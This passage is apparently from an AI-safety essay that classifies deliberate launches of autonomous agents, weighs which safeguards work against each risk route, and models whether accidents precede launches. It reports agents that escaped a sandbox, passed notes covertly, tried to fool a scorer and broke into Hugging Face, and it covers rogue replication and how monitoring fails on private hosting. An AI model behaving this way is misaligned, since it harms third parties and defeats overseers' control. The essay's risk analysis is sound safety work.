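| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | Social harms, malicious uses, loss of control | Loss of control |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Misuse, and arguably misalignment; neither if the launcher trained the model |
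| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Strategic competition, terrorism, loss of control | Loss of control |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Malfunctions |
| *Signals in the Noise* | Loss of control, with malicious use left out | Unclear once nobody directs the agent |

### The case for each answer

The argument for calling a deliberate launch misuse is that the agent and any harm it does result from a person's decision, and the software may have worked perfectly. Similarly, if someone releases a plague, we blame that person rather than a fault in the bacteria. Calling a launch misuse also keeps attention on the person, whom police can sometimes find before anything happens.

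However, "use" suggests that the person is still doing something with the AI. A hacker who runs an extortion scheme through a coding agent keeps using it, but someone who launches an agent and then deletes the password has stopped. Misuse also implies a harmful goal, which most reckless launchers don't have.

People who call it misalignment can mean either of two things. One is that the agent's goals conflict with what nearly everyone else wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts an AI as misaligned if its goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society more broadly. An agent that faithfully carries out a plan for mass murder would qualify, but so would a guided missile with some AI in it, fired by an army that has full control of it. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish an AI that nobody can stop from an ordinary weapon.

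The other meaning is that the agent's goals no longer match the launcher's. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) distinguishes static alignment, in which an AI's goals match a person's goals now, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching even if the person changes their mind. Dynamic alignment requires some way for the AI to learn about the change. An agent whose launcher has given up contact with it usually has no way to do so, and can be statically aligned at best. The mismatch can arise without any change in the agent. Within hours of releasing his worm, Robert Morris wanted it to stop, but it carried on as before.

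This is a good argument about agents that run for a long time, but it applies less well to an agent that does terrible damage in its first week, while its launcher still approves of everything it does.

The argument for a third category is that someone starts the agent with intent, as in ordinary misuse, but nobody controls it afterwards, as in an accident at an AI company. Someone who studies only misuse or only accidents will miss part of the problem. A company's misuse team looks for customers with bad intentions, who may be gone by the time the agent does any harm. A researcher who studies accidental misalignment may assume that the developer would have wanted to prevent the disaster.

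Reckless launchers are another reason to want more than two categories. In the forum discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter interprets David Krueger as saying that much of the risk of catastrophe comes from negligence, which falls between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, thought that "accident" could already imply blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah is probably right about the word, but a launcher who knowingly gives up control has done something more specific than designing a bad product.

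Some of the recklessness may also be structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they worried that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. People who turn off an agent's approval step because it wastes their time face a milder version of the same pressure. If thousands of people face it, stopping one of them hardly changes the risk, and changing the software's defaults makes more sense.

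The drawback of adding categories is that somebody can always find another case that falls between the existing ones. Shah and colleagues recommend applying both misuse and misalignment measures to mixed cases, and suggest that future work look for measures specific to those cases. A third category would be worth having if such measures exist.

### Sorting the cases

Two questions do more to separate the cases than the labels do. Did the launcher want harm? Does the agent still pursue what the launcher wanted? (Harm here means what the people affected would call harm, since a successionist may not see humanity's replacement that way.)

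| | The agent still pursues what the launcher wanted | The agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The launcher wanted harm** | ChaosGPT, if its user was serious; a successionist release | None of the four cases |
| **The launcher did not want harm** | The unattended coding agent, for the most part | The Morris worm |

ChaosGPT's user told it to destroy humanity, and it obeyed, though badly, by looking for weapons and followers. If the user was joking, the case moves to the bottom row. The column is then hard to choose, because the agent pursued a goal its user didn't share but in doing so produced the funny video the user presumably wanted.

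A successionist who released an agent to replace humanity would be in the same box as a serious ChaosGPT user, though for a different reason. The successionist wants the agent to pursue its own goals, so those goals could change a good deal without disappointing them. The case would move to the right-hand column only if the agent turned out to be an unworthy successor, for instance by filling the world's data centres with pointless calculations.

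Morris wanted his worm to spread quietly, but it overloaded the machines it reached. A worm has no goals in the way that an agent does, and this one followed its code exactly, but the code didn't do what Morris intended. Researchers worry about the same kind of mismatch when an AI has a badly specified goal.

The coding agent is the hardest to place. Its operator wanted it to fix scientific software, and it kept submitting fixes for days after it published its article attacking Scott Shambaugh. It is on the left because, apart from the article, it did the job it was given. Someone who gives the article more weight could reasonably move the agent to the right. If the operator ordered the article, the case is plain misuse and belongs in the top left.

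The closest example for the empty box is the helper agent that ChaosGPT started, which disobeyed by replying that it was focused only on peace. That disobedience was welcome, but it might not be in a more capable agent, because an agent that abandoned a plan to kill one group of people could end up with a goal that was just as bad for everybody.

The top left of the table is roughly what people mean by misuse, and the bottom right is roughly what they mean by misalignment. Neither word fits the bottom left, where the launcher meant no harm and the agent did its job, but someone was hurt in the process. A deliberate launch can fall into any of the boxes because neither of the table's questions is about control. Of the three real launches, only Morris's program could not be recalled. ChaosGPT's user and the coding agent's operator could have switched their agents off. The best reason for a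 third category is therefore the launcher's lack of control over the agent, which most of the known cases involved only in a weak form.

### Which safeguards work on which route

The label matters in practice if it changes what people should do. The table gives a rough judgement of how well six kinds of safeguard work against a person who misuses an AI while keeping control of it, an accident at an AI company, and the two main kinds of deliberate launch.

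| Safeguard | Misuse by a person who stays in charge | Accident at a company | Malicious launch | Reckless launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Little, and may help the attacker | The main remedy | Little, and may help the launcher | Good, if the launcher leaves it in place |
| Refusals | Some | Little | Little with open weights | Some |
| Limits on weights and computing | Good until someone publishes the weights | Little, since the company has both | Good until someone publishes the weights | Good until someone publishes the weights |
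| Monitoring | Good on a company's servers | Good | Poor on private hardware | Fair |
| Deterrence | Fair | Good | Poor | Good |
| Response after release | Stopping the person usually stops the harm | Essential | Essential | Essential, and the launcher may help |

A malicious launch closely resembles ordinary misuse until the agent starts running, and an accident afterwards. A reckless launch is closer to an accident throughout, except that the person who causes it is a member of the public rather than a company with a safety team. It therefore makes sense to combine measures from both categories, as Shah and colleagues suggest, but to choose them by stage. Calling a launch misuse would be harmless if people also planned for what happens once the launcher no longer matters.

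#### Why obedience doesn't help

The label matters most for alignment training. Bengio argued that an AI that does what its operator intends would help a genocidal operator as much as any other. Perfect training would make the AI do what it is instructed to do, but in these cases the danger comes from the instruction.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the problem in terms of alignment's target, the person or people whose goals the AI shares. If the target is only the person who launches the AI, nothing in its goals protects anyone else, but an AI aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would refuse to help.

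Someone who launches a model with open weights can undo its safety training and give it goals of their choosing, using techniques that are available to everybody. One such technique is constitutional AI, in which one model's feedback trains another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that its developers admitted it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that unsolved alignment partly protects us from people who want to use AI to rule, because a dictator needs an AI that keeps obeying throughout a long plan. A person who wants human extinction has much less to lose from disobedience. People need very specific conditions to flourish, so most goals that a powerful AI might drift into would be bad for us, and such a launcher could quite possibly get what they want from a misaligned AI as well as an aligned one.

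Alignment training is much more useful against reckless launches. Someone who wants an agent to earn money has no reason to remove training that stops it from committing fraud or resisting shutdown, unless the training gets in the way of profit. Limited goals would help too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast "maximize pleasure", which has no limit in time or space, with "have fun tonight", and think that an AI with limited goals may be less inclined to seek power. A harness could give every goal an end date by default. This wouldn't stop a determined launcher, but many careless ones would probably never change the setting.

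#### Refusals, weights and computing power

Refusals have the same weakness as other safety training, and people can often get around them without retraining the model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a public competition in 2025 found more than 60,000 successful ways to defeat the safeguards of 19 AI models in commercial use. A launcher may not need to defeat any safeguards, because an instruction to stay running and make money sounds harmless, and a model that refuses to help with weapons could still accept it.

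Limits on weights and computing power work against malicious and reckless people alike, because they don't depend on what the launcher says or wants. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to track advanced chips and companies to guard the weights of their best models. Shah and colleagues add that few people inside a company should be able to access the weights on their own, which would matter most if an employee were a successionist. But open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely that even perfect security at the leading companies would delay an outside launcher by about a year at most, unless developers also stopped publishing the weights of dangerous models.

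#### Monitoring and response

*Signals in the Noise* describes four ways to host an agent, from company cloud servers to fully private machines, and finds that outsiders can observe less as hosting becomes more private. A malicious launcher would presumably choose private hosting from the start. The agent would then not have to break out of a company's systems, a step that gives the company a chance to notice an escaping agent.

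Public complaints are another source of information. *Signals in the Noise* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 183,000 AI conversation transcripts shared by users. It found 698 credible incidents of scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. Complaints can reveal reckless launchers, who are often surprised by what their agents do and post about it, but malicious launchers have no reason to complain when an agent behaves badly.

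Deterrence depends on whether the launcher has something to lose, which neither label tells us.

A deliberate launch differs most from ordinary misuse in the response needed after the release. Arresting a hacker who directs an AI usually ends the attack, but a launched agent keeps running after its launcher is arrested, and somebody still has to find its copies, freeze its money and repair the flaws it exploits. An accidental escape requires the same work, but a company whose agent escapes will normally help, whereas a malicious launcher who is still free may keep supplying the agent with servers and money.

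Some measures are specific to deliberate launches. Investigators need to treat the launcher and the agent as separate targets. Leniency towards reckless launchers who come forward could quickly get investigators the agent's files and passwords. Alignment research can help even against a malicious launcher, because defenders need AI they can trust to go after the agent.

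## Whether deliberate launches would come first, and how much risk they add

How much effort should go into preventing deliberate launches depends partly on whether accidents are likely to happen sooner. Bengio called intentionally building a rogue AI the fastest route to one, but a launcher usually has to wait for a good enough model. The leading companies reach each new level of capability first, so for some months only they can have an accident with it.

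### A race with a handicap

Suppose the best closed models become capable of escaping and surviving on their own, and open-weight models reach the same level L months later. Each month there is a chance h that a company has an accidental escape. Suppose also that somebody deliberately launches an agent as soon as an open-weight model is good enough. The chance that the accident comes first is then

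1 − (1 − h)^L

If the lag is 10 months and the chance of an accident is 2 percent a month, the chance of at least one accident during the lag is 18 percent. If the monthly chance is 10 percent, it rises to 65 percent.

Ten months is probably too long an estimate of the lag for late 2026. In October, the *Open-weight models* page from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. On a broader index of ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May. The AI Security Institute put the open-weight model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking, down from the gaps of six to ten months it had measured earlier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February.

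*How far behind are open models?* gives a higher estimate, with a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, so the private tests could be the better guide. Still, the cyber figure seems most relevant to an agent that has to break into other people's machines, and seven months is a reasonable value to use.

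| Lag | Accident first, if h is 2% | Accident first, if h is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8% | 34% |
| 7 months | 13% | 52% |
| 10 months | 18% | 65% |

With a seven-month lag, an accident is the more likely to come first only if its monthly chance is above about 9 percent.

But the model understates the chance that an accident comes first, in two ways. These lags compare release dates, but companies run their models internally before release, and accidents can happen during that time too. Three months of internal use would bring a seven-month lag back to ten months. The model also assumes that somebody launches an agent at the first opportunity. If a launch instead has a 2 percent chance each month once open-weight models are ready, the same as an accident, then the accident has about a 57 percent chance of coming first, because it has seven months without competition and even odds afterwards.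 So the answer depends at least as much on how eager and able launchers are as on the lag. The user behind ChaosGPT took six days but only had to edit a few lines of text, whereas building an agent that can spread still takes a skilled team.

A launcher could avoid the lag by paying for access to a closed model on the day of its release. But the company could refuse the requests or cancel the account, so this approach would suit a short attack better than an agent meant to last for years.

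Stealing the weights would be much worse. The thief could have a model before its release, and no company could cut it off, although running it would take a lot of hardware. If we add a 1 percent monthly chance of theft and launch to the calculation, the chance of an accident coming first stays at about 13 percent, assuming a seven-month lag and a 2 percent accident rate. But after a theft, the defenders would face one of the strongest models in existence instead of one that was half a year old.

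### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site that had hosted GPT-4chan. Nobody had asked them to. An OpenAI technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both describe the incident. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI to produce METR's account.

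OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had put the agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but some that were looking for a way to cheat noticed that they all shared a service for downloading software and could use it to leave notes. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

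The agents then used a flaw in the same service to reach the internet. They found passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used these along with flaws in the site's own systems to get further in. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Between 11 and 13 July they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded private code.

OpenAI and METR differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for the solutions to their tasks, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The attack seems to have been unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got those answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

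OpenAI missed some early chances to stop this. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, but they were advised that they didn't need to stop the test. After the agents' activity crashed the software service on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of models and had locked down the weights, though it found one more version running on 29 July.

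### Why it was not a lasting escape

People disagree about whether to call these agents rogue. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom discusses an article that denied they were rogue, and calls the incident "the clearest warning shot so far". The agents came close to being rogue for about twelve days, mostly because OpenAI didn't know what they were doing, and it could stop them once it knew.

OpenAI could stop the agents by ending the tests because the model was running on its own computers. The agents used other people's servers to pass on messages and run commands, but they needed OpenAI's machines to work out what to do next.

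Their goal was also finite, since an agent has nothing more to do once it has passed or failed a test. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others. An agent with orders to survive would have little reason to do that. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and the attack lost its main coordinators.

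However, the earlier agents had left keys and code in storage. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found these and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. So even after stopping every copy of an agent, investigators may still have to find everything it left behind.

METR's account has limits. Its staff mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July and had to rely on AI agents to read much of the material, because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI agreed the scope with METR and could remove confidential information. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

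### Which route is ahead

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several accidents that summer. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. OpenAI reported further incidents at two outside testing partners. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* also describes tests by the AI Security Institute in which models tried to trick real people into putting malware into an open-source project.

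So far, accidents are clearly ahead of deliberate launches in leading advanced agents to attack strangers without anyone's approval. No deliberate launch described yet has shown nearly as much skill as the Hugging Face break-in. But these accidents happened in tests where companies had asked models to hack, often with safeguards turned off, so they are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do the same.

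They also overstate h, the monthly chance of a lasting escape. An agent inside a company would have to copy a very large model to machines the company doesn't control, find enough chips to run it, and keep them, whereas a launcher with an open-weight model starts with the weights and a server. Getting out of a sandbox may have become fairly common by mid-2026, but a lasting escape is much harder. A few months without a lasting escape wouldn't prove that such escapes are rare. If the chance were 10 percent a month, there would still be a 59 percent chance of none in five months.

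The break-in also shows what a launcher might do later. OpenAI expects attackers to develop groups of agents like these and calls such attacks "a credible near-term threat". If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, one should match the best closed models on sale in July 2026 by about January or February 2027, though matching the unreleased research model may take longer. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

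A launcher would still have far less computing power than OpenAI, which started tens of thousands of agents in its tests. Some of those agents could reason for much longer than its customers' agents can. Somebody with one rented machine could run only a few agents at a time.

It therefore seems most likely that companies will first have more accidents that they can end, and that someone will then deliberately launch a fairly weak agent that survives for a while because its launcher has given it somewhere to run. It is much harder to say which route would lead to the first catastrophe, because a launcher is more likely to want one but a company is more likely to have a model that could cause it.

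### Rogue replication since 2024

METR was studying rogue replication in 2024. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term for cases where agents learn to copy themselves, obtain computing power and avoid being shut down, and then keep running without authorisation after their task is over. The organisation that first deployed them might think it had switched them all off.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's 2024 work for the idea that the ability to replicate without help would put AI systems beyond human control. It predicts that shutting down servers would no longer be a remedy once an AI could do this reliably.

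Progress since 2024 has been uneven. Laboratory tests have shown that agents can now copy themselves to weakly protected machines, but in early 2026 they could barely earn any money. They can also work alone for much longer. Air and colleagues, citing METR's figures from 2026, report that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, the tasks would be 64 times as long after two years. OpenAI showed in July that shutting down servers still works in some cases.

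The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variant of the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, depicts AIs replicating without human oversight from mid-2026. The July incident happened at about that time, but its agents did not become a self-sustaining population.

By 2026 METR was also studying "rogue deployments", in which an AI runs inside an AI company without the company's permission or oversight. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* proposes classifying AI catastrophes by whether they involve one. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains why a model might start one: companies train models to solve problems by almost any available means, and METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The same tendency led to the Hugging Face break-in.

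Rogue deployments, in which an agent hides inside an AI company, make it more likely that an accident comes before a deliberate launch. The hidden agent can use the company's best model and chips, so it doesn't have to move the weights or pay for hardware. Someone launching an agent from outside doesn't have that access. But the company can still turn off its machines if it discovers the agent in time.

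### Bengio's poll

Even if accidents come first, deliberate launches could add a lot to the total risk or hardly anything. The formula from Bengio's poll for experts gives a rough way to estimate this. PA is the chance that people learn to build an affordable superhuman AI within ten years, PB that somebody then gives one a catastrophic goal on purpose, PC that somebody's instructions make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and PD that existing defences hold. All four assume that society makes no relevant changes to its structure or regulations. The risk is

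PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of the two dangerous kinds of instruction happens.

Suppose PA is 50 percent, PB is 30 percent and PD is 50 percent. The table shows the risk with and without intentional catastrophic instructions, for a high and a low value of PC. (These values are only illustrations.)

| | PC is 60% | PC is 10% |
|---|---|---|
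| Total risk | 18% | 9.25% |
| Risk if PB were zero | 15% | 2.5% |
| Added by catastrophic instructions | 3 points | 6.75 points |

The added risk is PA × PB × (1 − PC) × (1 − PD). It is small when PC is high, because somebody would probably have caused the disaster anyway. If PC were zero, the same instructions would add 7.5 percentage points.

This is why deliberate launches matter more as alignment improves. Better alignment lowers PC, since fewer ordinary instructions would produce a dangerous AI, but it does little to stop someone who instructs an AI to cause a catastrophe. In the example, the total risk falls by about half, but the share from catastrophic instructions rises from 17 to 73 percent. A government that had been spending its whole safety budget on alignment would by then have good reason to shift some of it to guarding model weights and finding launchers.

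But better alignment should also help the defenders, who could then trust stronger AI systems of their own. If PD rose to 80 percent while PC fell to 10 percent, the total risk would be 3.7 percent. Catastrophic instructions would add only 2.7 points of that, slightly less than the 3 points before. Their share would still be 73 percent, so deliberate launches can become a larger share of the total risk even when the risk they add falls.

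### What the formula leaves out

PB and PC don't separate deliberate launches from accidents. Bengio's example of a dangerous instruction under PC gives an AI a strong goal of self-preservation, which a person could do knowingly. PC would cover both a successionist who told an AI to fend for itself and a company whose agent developed harmful subgoals by accident. PB includes people who order an AI to do something terrible but keep control of it, which is misuse rather than a deliberate launch.

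Moving the knowing launchers out of PC can change the result a lot. Suppose PC is 60 percent, combining a 30 percent chance that somebody knowingly creates a self-preserving AI with a separate 43 percent chance of a true accident. The total risk is still 18 percent, but without any of the intentional acts it would be about 11 percent. The intentional acts therefore add about 7 points, not 3.

The formula also treats the two kinds of instruction as independent, but they probably aren't, since both become more likely if powerful AI is cheap and badly guarded. In the extreme case, where catastrophic instructions happen only in worlds that also have dangerously misaligned AI, they add nothing to the risk when PC is 60 percent. But each could also make the other less likely, because a frightening accident might persuade governments to restrict access before anyone launched an AI on purpose. If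 the two never happened together, catastrophic instructions would add the full 7.5 points. Nobody could distinguish these cases using a poll that covered only the four separate probabilities.

Finally, the formula uses a single value for defence, although defenders may do better against one route than the other. A malicious launcher can choose when to launch, can hide the hardware, and won't help the defenders as OpenAI did in July. But a company's model is likely to be stronger. The next table gives each route its own chance of being stopped and keeps PA at 50 percent, PB at 30 percent and PC at 60 percent.

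| Defences stop catastrophic instructions | Defences stop misaligned AI | Added by catastrophic instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5.3 points |
| 30% | 70% | 8.6 points |
| 70% | 30% | 2.6 points |

(The first row is higher than the 3 points from Bengio's formula because defenders now have to succeed twice if both things happen.)

The bottom row seems most accurate for a launcher with an open-weight model, because the defenders would have models at least several months ahead and far more computing power. A launcher with stolen weights would not have the older model or a company willing to help, so the middle row would be the better guess.
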